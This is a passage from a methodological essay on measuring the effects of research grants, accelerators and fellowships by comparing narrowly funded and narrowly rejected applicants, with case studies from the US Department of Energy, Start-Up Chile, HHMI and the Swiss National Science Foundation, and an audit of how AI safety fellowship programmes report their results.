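The venture capital result is the best supported. Before the competitions, 9.1 per cent of the companies just above the cutoff and 8.4 per cent of those just below it had raised venture capital, a difference that chance easily explains. Afterwards the gap was 10 percentage points. The standard error in Howell's online appendix is 3.4 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points.

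The size of the estimated effect depends on how the regression treats rank. When the 2014 draft fitted a separate curve on each side of the cutoff, the estimate rose to 17 points with two places on each side and 23 points with three, then fell to 11.5 with all the data. Howell acknowledges that with so few places in each competition, it is hard to separate the effect of winning from the effect of rank. The estimates are all positive, but "doubled" is only a rough description of the effect's size.

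The patent figures are less robust. More than half of the companies had no cited patents after the award, and some had hundreds or thousands of citations, so a few companies can strongly affect the percentage change in the average. The appendix also gives an estimate that reduces the influence of extreme cases by taking the logarithm of each company's count, after adding one because zero has no logarithm. The estimated increase is about 40 per cent, with a confidence interval from 4 to 87 per cent. The revenue figure of 52 to 63 per cent is also uncertain, because Howell's data did not show when a company first earned revenue, and some may have done so before they applied.

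The winners' gains do not seem to have come from the losers in the same competition. Howell found that losing companies were as likely to raise venture capital when their competition had several winners as when it had one (a difference of 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1). This doesn't rule out displacement, because the investors might otherwise have backed companies that never applied. Comparing winners with losers may also miss benefits to other inventors. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* uses the same department's grants and estimates that for every patent a recipient produces, other inventors who benefit from the research produce three more.

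### Why the larger grant did less

The evidence on the second grant is weaker because each competition had too few second-round applicants to rank and compare near a cutoff. Howell instead compared all winners with all losers, 919 applications in total. If the department picked the better companies, this comparison overstates the grant's effect, but Howell still found little effect. Even the effect on patents faded when Howell included companies that had won before.

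The likely explanation is that many of the most promising companies had dropped out of the comparison. Howell's 2022 NBER summary, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, reports that almost 40 per cent of first-grant winners never applied for the second. Her 2014 draft reports that more than half of the winners that had raised venture capital did not apply. Some no longer needed the money, and others could not apply because outside investors owned more than half of the company. The small effect was therefore measured only among companies that applied for the second grant two years on, so it doesn't show that $1 million would have been useless to the rest.

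Brown and Howell (2018), in *The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes*, went further and calculated that the department would have raised the programme's effect on patents by a factor of 2.5 if it had spent all its second-grant money on first grants. In 2012 it spent $38 million on 257 first grants and $112 million on 111 second grants, so the change would have paid for about 750 more first grants, making roughly four times as many in total. The department would then have funded six or seven of the 11 applicants in an average competition, but the estimate comes from companies near a cutoff that usually fell after the first or second place.

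Whether companies further down the list would benefit as much depends on how well the officials' ranks predict success. Howell found that rank was uninformative once she took the award into account, which would make it safe to fund further down. However, one analysis in her appendix uses each company's place from the top instead of its distance from the cutoff. With the award held constant, companies in ninth place were about 15 percentage points less likely to raise venture capital than those in second. The officials may have been able to recognise the weakest candidates but not to tell the leading ones apart.

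### Money or a seal of approval

Investors might have backed the winners because they took the award as a sign of quality, much as reviewers may do with a Veni. Howell calls this certification and tested for it using the ranks, which investors never see. If officials could spot good companies, those with higher ranks should have done better than others on the same side of the cutoff, but near the cutoff they did not. An investor who knew this would learn nothing from the award. Howell concludes that the grants helped companies by paying for prototypes and tests, which let them show investors that their technology worked.

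The argument depends on investors knowing how little the ranking reveals. They may not, and Howell says she cannot rule certification out. She also interviewed about 30 venture capitalists, and nearly all said the grants did not serve as certification, though people do not always know what influences them.

Winning had a larger effect when the grant was larger, which is some evidence that the money mattered and not just the label. In 2008 and 2009 the first grant was worth $100,000, and winning it raised the chance of getting venture capital by 9 percentage points. In 2010 and 2011 it was worth $150,000, and the effect was 18 points. But the difference between the two effects has a standard error of 4.5 points, so it only just passes the usual test of significance. The later years also differed in other ways, including a surge of federal stimulus money.

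### Start-Up Chile's two selections

Start-Up Chile, an accelerator that the Chilean government launched in 2010, let researchers study money and training at separate cutoffs. Accelerators take in groups of young companies for a fixed period and try to speed up their growth. Each company received six months in a shared office in Santiago and about $40,000, without giving up any ownership. After two months, companies could compete for a place in what *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) calls the entrepreneurship school. Its members met monthly with staff, other founders and industry experts, who set goals with them and checked their progress. Members also met prominent visitors, represented the programme at public events and appeared on its website.

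For the first selection, three to five randomly assigned judges scored each application from 1 to 10, and an outside company ranked the applicants by their average score. The government had already decided how many to admit, normally 100 in each cohort. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee subtracted each cohort's cutoff from the ranks and pooled the 3,258 applicants from seven cohorts. Officials favoured early-stage companies, and some winners declined, so the design is fuzzy. Among applicants within 50 places of the cutoff, ranking above it raised the chance of taking part by 30 percentage points.

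For the second selection, companies gave a five-minute pitch, and a different set of judges scored them from 0 to 5. Staff had no official cutoff, but they usually rejected companies that scored below 3.6. Eight per cent of the companies that scored between 3.1 and 3.5 entered the school, compared with 54 per cent of those between 3.6 and 4.0. This part of the study covers four cohorts and 276 companies, of which 59 entered the school.

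Every company that pitched already had the money and the office, so comparing companies on either side of the 3.6 cutoff shows what the school added. The same comparison at the admission cutoff shows what the money and office did for companies that would otherwise have had neither. Some admitted companies later entered the school, but leaving them out did not change the results.

### Both estimates and their precision

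The programme had not followed up the companies it rejected, so Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee searched for every applicant on Facebook, LinkedIn and CB Insights, a database of start-up investments. They also sent a survey to all applicants, but only 9 per cent replied. The table gives the web search results in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Service and outcome | Raw gap | Cutoff estimate |
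|---|---|---|
| Money and office: raised outside capital | 6.2 (1.1) | −0.5 (8.9) |
| Money and office: company survived | 30.5 (2.1) | −3.7 (23.3) |
| School: raised outside capital | 9.1 (5.2) | 21.0 (11.8) |
| School: company survived | 10.0 (7.1) | 8.7 (18.3) |

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee conclude that the school helped companies grow and that there is no evidence that money and office space did so alone. There is indeed no such evidence, but the study had little chance of finding any. With a standard error of 8.9 percentage points, it would probably have detected only an effect of about 25 points. Only 2.6 per cent of all applicants raised outside capital, so the money could have doubled or trebled a company's chances of doing so without producing a detectable effect.

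The estimate for the school is larger but also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −2 to 44 points. Other bandwidths and curves gave estimates of 25 to 35 points, with even wider margins of error. In a separate survey of participants, which 72 per cent answered, the estimated effect was 46 points with a standard error of 20. That estimate fell by about half with narrower bandwidths and was then far from statistically significant.

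The study also reports that the school trebled the average capital raised, from $37,000 to $112,000, but this mostly reflects an increase in the number of companies that raised any money. The underlying estimate is an increase of 3.0 on a logarithmic scale, where a company that has raised nothing counts as 0 and one that has raised $1 million counts as 13.8. If the school led an extra 21 per cent of companies to raise $1 million instead of nothing, the average on this scale would rise by 0.21 × 13.8 = 2.9.

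The claim that training works better than money requires evidence that the two effects differ. The estimates are 21.5 points apart. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 15 points, and the confidence interval runs from −7 to 50, which includes zero. The estimates also describe different companies. The estimate for money covers applicants who barely got in, while the estimate for training covers participants who chose to compete for the school and pitched moderately well.

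Two facts raise some doubt about the second cutoff. First, companies above 3.6 were more likely to have raised money before joining, though only from sources such as family and friends. Adjusting for earlier capital barely changed the estimate. Second, no written rule set the cutoff, so Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee identified it from the pattern of decisions and from talking to staff. But neither the judges nor the companies knew about it, so they had no reason to push a score from 3.5 to 3.6.

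### What pooling assumes

Pooling rounds reduces the error due to chance, but not an error that every round shares. If 10 per cent of near misses and 20 per cent of narrow winners succeed, the difference between one narrow winner and one near miss has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points. The standard error of the average difference is 10 points with 25 such pairs and 2.5 points with 400.

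Such an error arises if decision-makers put the cutoff at a natural break in quality. The last applicant admitted is then clearly better than the first one rejected in every round, and combining 400 rounds will give a precise but biased answer. The ranking must therefore come before the decision, and the cutoff must depend on something other than a break in quality, such as the budget. Start-Up Chile fixed the number of applicants it would admit in advance. The Energy Department kept ranking and funding decisions in separate offices, although Howell notes that the number of awards depended partly on how many applicants officials considered good enough to fund.

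As in the Veni competitions, a difference of one place in the ranking can also reflect very different gaps in quality. In the invented fellowship, one place separates scores of 78 and 77 out of 100 in spring, but 8.1 and 6.0 out of 10 in autumn. Howell addressed this by using fifths of each competition's ranking instead of individual places, and the effect on venture capital remained at 9 to 10 points. Start-Up Chile scored all pitches on one scale, but staff applied the cutoff more strictly in some cohorts than in others. In one cohort they accepted 4 of the 11 companies that scored between 3.1 and 3.5, and in another they accepted none of the 33 in that range. If a funder keeps the original scores as well as the ranks, researchers can check whether the result changes when they drop the rounds with a wide score gap at the cutoff.

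A pooled estimate is useful only if the effects it averages are similar. The first energy grant raised the chance of venture capital by 11 points in competitions with a single winner and by 9 points in those with more, so it is reasonable to combine them. The effect varied more with company age. It was 14 points for companies less than ten years old and 5 points for older ones, so the average would understate the effect for an agency that funds only new companies. The effect can also depend on the kind of competition. The Cato Institute (2022) reports separate results for US Air Force small-business competitions with a set topic and those open to any idea. Winning an open competition raised the chance of later venture capital by 5.4 points.

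### A fellowship is also a bundle

A research fellowship often provides a stipend, a mentor and a credential that later employers recognise. A fellow who crosses the cutoff gets all of them at once, so the jump in outcomes measures their combined effect:

jump at the cutoff = stipend + mentor + credential + any gain from having them together

More rounds would give a more precise estimate of the programme's total effect, but wouldn't show how much of it comes from the stipend, the mentoring or the credential. That matters to anyone who wants to expand or copy the programme. If most of the effect comes from the stipend, the organisers could give plain grants to more people and skip the mentoring. If most comes from the mentoring, the supply of good mentors limits how far the programme can grow. If most comes from the credential, fellows may be winning jobs that equally able people would otherwise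 have had.

Some applicants must receive one part of a funding package without the others, for reasons unrelated to their promise, before a study can separate the effects of the parts. A fellowship could offer narrowly rejected applicants only a stipend, or use a second score to assign scarce mentors after admitting its fellows. Such a study would need many more fellows than a study of the whole package, because each comparison uses only some of them. For example, Start-Up Chile had 3,258 applicants for its first selection but only 276 for its second.

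## Matched comparisons: Howard Hughes investigators and Swiss grant holders

Pooling small competitions still requires a ranking of the applicants. If a committee chooses winners without ranking the applicants, or a funder wants to know how its money affected winners far above the cutoff, researchers usually match funded people with similar unfunded ones and compare them. They have used this method to study elite American biologists with unusually long and flexible funding, and most of the applicants to Switzerland's main science funder.

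### Funding people or projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit organisation, spends almost $700 million a year on biomedical research. It appoints scientists as "investigators", who stay at their own universities. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared these investigators with similar scientists who relied on NIH grants. (Azoulay and Graff Zivin also worked on the study of NIH grants and company patents.)

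An NIH research grant typically pays for a specified project for three to five years, after which the scientist must compete for a renewal. HHMI usually appoints investigators for five years at first and lets them change projects whenever they like. If it drops them, it keeps funding them for two more years. Its first review is also lenient. About 16 per cent of investigators lost their appointment at that review, compared with 28 per cent at the second, and recent publications predicted who stayed only at the second.

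The study cites Mario Capecchi's work as an example of the risks that NIH discourages. In 1980 he asked the agency to fund three projects, and the reviewers advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway and shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007. By his own account, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had not produced strong results in time.

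The study tests whether long support for a person produces different research from shorter support for a project. Both groups of scientists had funding, so it cannot show what a grant does compared with no grant.

### Building a comparison group

Universities nominate a limited number of candidates to HHMI. A jury shortens the list, mostly based on the candidates' records, and then studies the rest in depth. It gives letter grades instead of fine-grained scores, and the standard for appointment depends on how strong the other candidates are. Azoulay and colleagues also had no information on the runners-up, so they could not compare applicants near a cutoff.

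The study compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won one of five early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. Juries of senior scientists had chosen the prize winners for their promise too. But the prizes were worth only about a third of a typical NIH grant, so the winners still needed NIH money.

The two groups were not yet comparable. Before their appointment, the investigators had published an average of 8.5 papers each in the top 1 per cent for citations, while the prize winners had published 3.7. Azoulay and colleagues therefore asked HHMI administrators what the jury looked for. The jury wanted evidence that candidates had done important work independently of their former supervisors and could run a laboratory. The researchers measured important independent work by counting highly cited papers with the scientist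 as last author, the position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. They measured the ability to run a laboratory by how much NIH money the scientist had already won.

A regression then used these measures, together with gender, degree, type of laboratory and career stage, to estimate each scientist's chance p of becoming an investigator. Four investigators had records too strong for any prize winner to match, and 45 prize winners had almost no chance of appointment. Removing them left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. To estimate the effect on people like the investigators, each investigator counts once and each prize winner counts with

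weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

A prize winner with a 50 per cent chance of appointment gets a weight of 1, and one with a 10 per cent chance gets a weight of one ninth.

| Earlier record | Investigators | Prize winners | p | Weight per prize winner | Prize winners after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 30, with 12 later hit papers each | 20, with 8 each | 0.6 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Good | 10, with 6 each | 90, with 4 each | 0.1 | 1/9 | 10 |

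The investigators average 10.5 hit papers and the prize winners 4.7, a raw gap of 5.8. After weighting, the prize winners have the same mix of records as the investigators, and their average rises to 7. The gap falls to 3.5 papers, so about 40 per cent of the raw gap came from the investigators' better records.

Azoulay and colleagues preferred to apply the weights to the change in each scientist's output between 1986–1994 and 1998–2006. Subtracting earlier output removes the influence of any trait, recorded or not, that raised a scientist's output equally in both periods.

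### More highly cited papers

The table shows how many more papers the investigators published than the prize winners, as percentages converted from the study's coefficients. All the estimates adjust for age and calendar year.

| Papers | No weights | Weighted | Change in output, no weights | Change in output, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 25% | 19% | 39% |
| Top 5% for citations | 108% | 67% | 34% | 55% |
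| Top 1% for citations | 162% | 126% | 44% | 97% |

The effect is larger for more highly cited papers whichever method is used, but its size is uncertain. The preferred estimate is 97 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 23 to 215 per cent. The weighted averages of the two groups stayed close for three years after the appointment and began to diverge only in the fourth or fifth year, so an evaluator who stopped after three years would have found no effect.

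If the investigators took more risks, they should also have failed more often. Azoulay and colleagues counted later papers that ranked lower for citations than anything the same scientist had published before, and found about 35 per cent more of them among investigators. But this count was not adjusted for total output, and investigators published 25 per cent more papers overall in the weighted comparison, which could account for most of the extra failures.

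The evidence on new topics comes from the subject keywords that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to papers. A keyword's age is the time since it first appeared in the library's database. Investigators' keywords were about 3 per cent younger than prize winners', or roughly seven months on an average of 23 years. Investigators had already used 8.5 per cent of the keywords on their later papers in their earlier ones, compared with 10.4 per cent for prize winners. Both differences suggest that investigators moved towards new subjects, though not very far.

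These results don't isolate the effect of long, flexible terms, because HHMI also gives its investigators generous budgets, detailed feedback and prestige. Prestige is probably a small part of the explanation, since Azoulay and colleagues cite separate research which found that appointment did little to raise citations to a scientist's earlier papers. The larger budgets are harder to rule out, because Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees.

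The jury may also have recognised scientists who were about to try something new, before their publications showed any sign of it. Azoulay and colleagues can't rule this out, but they argue that similar juries had chosen the prize winners and that the two groups had worked on equally novel topics beforehand. The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because HHMI's jury assessed the candidates' work several years later than the prize juries did, when there was much more of it to judge.

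### Matching on reviewers' scores

The Swiss study had information that the American one lacked, because the Swiss National Science Foundation grades every proposal and keeps the records of rejected applicants. *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (Heyard and Hottenrott, 2020) used 20,476 applications for project grants from 2005 to 2019, about 48 per cent of which succeeded. Heyard and Hottenrott found 8,793 applicants in a publication database and recorded for each year whether the person held a grant and how much they published.

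Reviewers grade proposals on six levels from D to A, which the study numbered from 1 to 6. For each researcher and year, Heyard and Hottenrott averaged the grades of all proposals from the previous four years. They estimated each researcher's chance of being funded from this average, the researcher's age, gender, field and type of institution, and the researcher's papers and citations from before the study began following them. They then paired each funded researcher with the most similar unfunded applicant in the same field and year.

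Suppose a funded biologist has an estimated 80 per cent chance of funding and an average grade of 4.0, and publishes six articles the next year. One unfunded biologist has a 78 per cent chance and a grade of 4.1, and publishes five. Another has a 55 per cent chance and a grade of 3.0, and publishes three. To combine the two measures, the researcher divides each difference by its typical spread, here 20 percentage points and one grade, and adds the squares:

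distance to the first = (2 ÷ 20)² + (0.1 ÷ 1)² = 0.02

distance to the second = (25 ÷ 20)² + (1 ÷ 1)² = 2.56

The actual formula also allows for the correlation between the two measures. The first biologist is the match, and the pair contributes a difference of one article. Matching with the second biologist would have given a difference of three. Funded researchers with no counterpart within a maximum distance are dropped.

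After matching, the two groups had almost the same average chance of funding (82 and 81 per cent) and the same average grade (3.9). But few unfunded people had such a high chance of funding, so the study used some of them repeatedly. About a tenth served as a match more than 160 times. The 43,936 matches therefore contain much less independent information than they would if each used a different unfunded person.

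### About one more article a year

The table gives the matched results for the three years after a funded year, converted to approximate percentages. Brackets mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 21% | 21% | 17% |
| Citations per article | 9% | (4%) | (3%) |
| Online attention score | 15% | (5%) | (11%) |

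The attention score counts mentions in sources such as news reports, policy documents, Wikipedia and social media. A separate regression, which allowed for each researcher's usual level of output, gave a similar result for articles. In it, an average researcher published 4.64 articles a year without a grant and 5.6 when leading a funded project. The paper also claims a similar effect on preprints, but researchers posted only 0.4 a year on average, so the estimated 30 per cent increase is about a tenth of a preprint a year.

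One extra article a year is several times Jacob and Lefgren's estimate for NIH research grants, which was about one extra article over five years. Heyard and Hottenrott suggest that displacement was weaker in Switzerland, where the foundation dominates project funding and unfunded applicants rarely had another large grant. Swiss researchers also had basic support from their universities, so the study still compares researchers who had more money with researchers who had less.

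Some of the difference may be bias. The matching used publications from before a researcher entered the study, so a match made in 2015 could be based on papers from 2000 to 2004. Someone whose career had since taken off would be more likely to win a grant and to publish, and the recent grades may not have reflected all of that. The study also followed everybody until 2019, including any who had left research. If people left because of a rejection, their missing papers are part of the grant's effect, but if they retired or left for another reason, those papers are wrongly counted as part of it. Retirement could help explain why the gap was larger among researchers over 65, which Heyard and Hottenrott interpret as a sign that grants keep older researchers productive.

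### The imaginary carrot

By contrast, another Swiss study, *The imaginary carrot* (Mariethoz, Herman and Dreiss, 2021), found no significant correlation between how much money scientists had raised and how much they published or how often others cited them. It covered ten years and 317 earth and environmental scientists, all of whom had received money from the foundation.

Heyard, Philipp and Hottenrott (2021), in *Imaginary carrot or effective fertiliser?*, objected that the data did not support such claims. They called the analysis simplistic because it averaged ten years together, which made it impossible to separate papers written before a grant from those written after. They also said that it did not account for other funding, that other researchers could not reproduce it, and that it overlooked evidence that writing a proposal can itself help research.

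Mariethoz, Herman and Dreiss (2021) answered in *Reply to the comment by Heyard et al* that timing did not matter for their purpose. They wanted to know whether hiring committees should treat grant income as a sign of excellence, and a correlation was enough for that. They also said that their sources were public, whereas the foundation's records on rejected applicants were not.

They also criticised the matched study. It counted papers, which are a poor measure of quality, and it treated a grant of 150,000 Swiss francs the same as one of 1.5 million. It had dropped 12 per cent of researchers because they had no unique database identifier. Almost a fifth of the rest had published nothing in the five years before the study began following them, and might not have been active researchers. Finally, two of the rejoinder's three authors worked for the foundation.

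The two findings can both be true, because Mariethoz and colleagues compared large grants with small ones, while Heyard and Hottenrott compared having a grant with not having one. A first grant might let a scientist hire a doctoral student and publish more, while a larger grant mainly pays for costly equipment or fieldwork. The correlation study by Mariethoz and colleagues therefore gives little reason to think that grants have no effect. The worry about inactive researchers is more serious, but the figure given for it is weak evidence, because many of those without earlier papers were probably young and everyone in the study had applied for a grant after 2010. The published version of the matched study came with an anonymised data set, which partly addresses the complaint about secrecy.

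### How strong would a hidden trait have to be?

Neither matched study recorded motivation. Suppose that highly motivated biologists publish two more articles a year than others with the same grades and record. Reviewers notice motivation in the proposals, so 60 per cent of the funded biologists are highly motivated, compared with 40 per cent of their matches. Then

bias = 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 articles

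If the average gap between matched pairs is one article, the grant accounts for only 0.6 of it.

A sensitivity test runs this calculation backwards. Nobody knows how common the hidden trait is in each group, so the researcher works out how much more common it would have to be among funded biologists than among their matches to explain the whole gap of one article. If motivation adds two articles, the difference would have to be 50 percentage points, for example 75 against 25 per cent. If it adds four articles, 25 points would be enough. If it adds less than one, it cannot explain all of the gap.

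A hidden trait that doubled researchers' output could explain the entire 21 per cent gap in the Swiss study if 57 per cent of funded researchers had it, compared with 30 per cent of unfunded researchers. A weaker trait would have to be much more unequally distributed. Men in the study published 46 per cent more than women, and a hidden trait with an equally strong link to output would have to be present in 82 per cent of funded researchers and 30 per cent of unfunded ones. Motivation seems unlikely to differ that much between people with the same grades. But career momentum might be almost that unequal, since the matching used old publication records and some researchers publish many times more than others.

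The HHMI result is harder to explain away completely. If a fifth of prize winners had a trait that doubled their number of top papers, and every investigator had it, the gap would be 67 per cent, still short of the estimated 97. If only 48 per cent of investigators had the trait, though, the remaining effect would no longer be statistically distinguishable from zero. The trait would also have to raise output only after the appointment, because the preferred estimate subtracts each scientist's earlier output. A readiness to take up new ideas, which the jury might have noticed, fits that description better than general talent does.

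### When to match

Even when there is a usable cutoff, matching is the better way to study winners who scored far above it. Heyard and Hottenrott preferred matching for this reason, since they expected grants to affect researchers differently. But matching can still leave out some winners. The four investigators with the strongest records dropped out of the HHMI comparison, so it doesn't measure the effect on them.

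When applicants have short records, matching is a poor substitute for comparing those just above and just below a funding cutoff. A senior scientist's publications show much of what a committee is judging. But a recent graduate may have one paper or none, and the committee may have decided on the basis of an interview or work test. Matching such applicants on degree and university would leave most of the selection bias in place.

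Matching on scores reduces this problem, but the researcher still has to explain why two people with the same score received different decisions. If one of them applied in a round with stronger competition, the difference is luck and the comparison is fair. But the panel may have seen something in one proposal that the score left out, and then the bias remains.

A funder with a cutoff can check for this bias by matching only applicants near the cutoff and comparing the result with the cutoff estimate. If the matched estimate is two extra papers and the cutoff estimate is one, with little uncertainty in either, the recorded traits are missing something important, and the matched estimate for the strongest winners is probably too high as well. If the two estimates agree, matching is more credible further up the ranking, though the committee may have had other reasons for choosing its favourites.

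## What AI safety fellowships and grant funds record about rejected applicants

AI safety fellowships give people training, mentors and often a stipend for a few weeks or months, to help them move into research or policy work on AI risk. Grant funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also give money directly to individuals to study, change careers or carry out a project. Many applicants have published too little for a study to match funded and rejected people by publication record, so a credible study would need the selectors' scores and would have to find out what the rejected applicants went on to do.

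### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

In 2026, an evaluation specialist audited how 17 AI safety programmes report their results. The programmes ranged from BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, to research fellowships such as MATS, LASR Labs and Anthropic Fellows. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes. They used AI to search for each programme's claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

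| What the programme has done publicly | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published the full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Published caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

The 17 cases overlap because the list includes both Kairos, a field-building organisation, and three programmes it runs (SPAR, Pathfinder and the Global Challenges Project). Counting these four entries as one leaves 14 organisations and does not change any count of zero.

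Without a survey's response rate, readers can't tell how far its result might be from the true figure. Suppose a programme has 100 alumni, 50 of them answer its survey, and 45 of those work in AI safety. The programme can truthfully report that 90 per cent of respondents work in the field, but the true share of alumni could be anywhere from 45 per cent, if none of the other 50 do, to 95 per cent, if all of them do. People who have left the field have less reason to answer, so the true share is probably below 90 per cent.

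Some of the highest figures for alumni careers came with the least explanation. LASR Labs stated in recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it had published no impact report. Talos, a European policy fellowship, reported 70 per cent in a donation appeal and gave the underlying numbers (58 of 83 alumni). BlueDot reported that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such roles or give the number of graduates. MATS and ARENA, which had published full reports, gave more modest figures and discussed their limitations.

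### What alumni figures leave out

The largest collection of fellows' careers also leaves out rejected applicants. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traces 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships through their LinkedIn profiles, and estimates that about 80 per cent of alumni still work in AI safety. Clay says it is an open question what share of fellows would have entered the field anyway, and asks for ideas on how to answer it.

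How many extra people a fellowship brings into AI safety depends on how many near misses end up there too, which the 80 per cent figure doesn't measure. If 75 per cent of near misses do, the fellowship brings in 5 extra people for every 100 it admits near the cutoff, compared with 50 if only 30 per cent do. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, pointed out in 2024 that people take such a course because the topic already interests them, so alumni who later work in the field might have done so anyway.

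The figure is also rough. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and produced the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment. The data cover only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who left the field may have removed it. A study of rejected applicants would have to search for them by name, since people don't usually list rejections. It should search for the fellows by name too, because otherwise it would compare only the fellows who chose to advertise their link to AI safety with all the rejected applicants.

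Of the 647 fellows in Clay's data, 139 had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 had done one afterwards. If people can get into a second fellowship after completing one, some narrowly rejected applicants can probably find another programme too. That would reduce the measured effect of any single programme.

Fellowship alumni can displace other job candidates in the same way. If an alumnus takes a research post that an equally good candidate would have filled, the fellowship changes who does the work but not how much gets done. None of the 17 programmes had published evidence on this. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came closest, by reporting 15 cases in which an employer hired somebody it had not otherwise been considering. A comparison of fellowship applicants cannot measure this displacement, because it does not follow the other candidates for the job, and only the employer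 knows which of them it would have hired.

### Whether the scores exist

The auditor also asserted that all 17 programmes reject most of their applicants, score them numerically and hold their contact details. If so, each could run a near-miss study from its own files. But the audit counted only what the programmes have published, so its counts do not support the auditor's assertion.

Programmes probably keep rejected applicants' contact details, since they must be able to tell people their decisions. It is less certain that they have comparable scores. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes a composite score with a cutoff between stages. However, MATS says that each of its research streams reviewed its own applications until summer 2026, so earlier scores may not mean the same thing in different streams.

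For other programmes, the best clue to what they record is how they treat the people they turn down. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Many sent everyone the same letter, however close the applicant had come. SPAR had a separate letter for a top 10 per cent, and Horizon, which places people in US policy jobs, made a special offer to its highest-rated rejected applicants. Two programmes outside that comparison also treated near misses differently. Lateral Workshop sent them a different email, and ML4Good had seven versions of its letter and put near misses on a waiting list.

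A programme that sends near misses a separate letter has sorted its applicants, but it may not have given them fine-grained scores or kept those scores. Its near-miss group could include both the first applicant below the cutoff and the thirtieth. There is direct evidence of a numerical score at MATS and signs of a ranking at SPAR and Horizon. At most of the other programmes, the claim that usable scores exist has not been confirmed.

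Even where scores exist, assessors may not agree on what they mean. A technical hiring manager who replied to the audit described a recruitment round that failed because the panel members had different ideas of a strong candidate, which the final scores had hidden. This would be a serious problem for choosing fellows, but not necessarily for a cutoff study, because if scores near the cutoff are mostly noise, the applicants on either side of it are more alike. The researcher still needs to know which panel scored each applicant, since a panel with its own standards may also have its own cutoff.

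The support a programme gives narrowly rejected applicants can also affect the study's results. Horizon invites its top rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington, gives them $400 of credit for help with applications and adds them to lists of promising candidates. Comparing narrow winners with these applicants would measure how much more the fellowship does than this support. If the fellowship raised the chance of a policy job by 20 percentage points and the support raised it by 8, the comparison would show an effect of 12 percentage points.

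Encouraging letters can have a similar effect. Traag and colleagues recommended telling near misses how close they came, because many give up after a rejection. A programme that does this may keep good people in the field, but its near misses will no longer show what happens after an ordinary rejection, so it should record which letter each applicant received.

### Unpublished evaluations and an absolute bar

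Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that evaluations may have been done without being published. He said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS and never shared them, and he expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. He is right that the audit can't rule out unpublished evaluations. But people outside Coefficient Giving can't tell whether those investigations followed rejected applicants or relied on alumni's own accounts, which matters more than how detailed they were.

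He agreed that an independent evaluation by a capable team would be better still, but he doubted whether such a team could be found, because judging the value of a fellow's research requires expertise in AI safety that grantmakers struggle to hire. That is a good reason to be cautious about ranking research agendas, but finding out whether narrowly rejected applicants got jobs in the field takes much less specialist knowledge.

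ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. According to ML4Good, the assessment includes a survey response rate, an estimate for alumni who did not reply, and the full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures after running the courses but before surveying alumni. It has not yet followed any rejected applicants but aims to do so for its next cohort.

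ML4Good also has some of the records this would require. Its *Autumn '26 Re-application* form is for people who were selected for an earlier bootcamp but could not attend. They can apply again without updating their information, so ML4Good must have kept their applications. A study should still count these people as accepted applicants, since some may have turned down the bootcamp for a better opportunity.

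ML4Good sometimes adjusts the number of places to how many applicants meet its standard. If 100 people apply and 15 meet it, for example, it runs the bootcamp for 15, although it would have taken 25 if that many had been good enough. The cutoff in such a case reflects a judgment of quality, whereas the auditor had described cutoffs as relatively arbitrary, a result of having too few places.

A cutoff study may still be possible when a program uses an absolute bar, as long as staff don't adjust scores to fit their decisions or set the bar at a visible drop in quality. In ML4Good's experience, the 15th and 16th applicants are usually very similar, but most of the benefit comes from the best few participants, whom a cutoff study would not cover.

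### Programmes that followed the people they rejected

Two related programmes show that tracking rejected applicants is practical. Both were connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good, and taught AI risk as one of several subjects.

Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* describes a programme for students and people early in their careers that ran from October 2022 to April 2023. About 400 people applied, 25 started and 21 finished. At the end, the organisers surveyed the fellows and the top 30 rejected applicants, excluding those rejected because they were already heavily involved in effective altruism. They offered the rejected applicants a $20 gift card, and 14 of the 30 replied. That response rate of 47 per cent compares with 9 per cent for Start-Up Chile's survey of all applicants.

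| Outcome | Fellows | Rejected applicants who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Made career changes that they thought would increase their impact | 92% | 71% |
| Average satisfaction with the programme, or with what they did instead | 9.6 out of 10 | 6.7 out of 10 |
| Did something similar to Future Academy instead | – | 4 of 14 |

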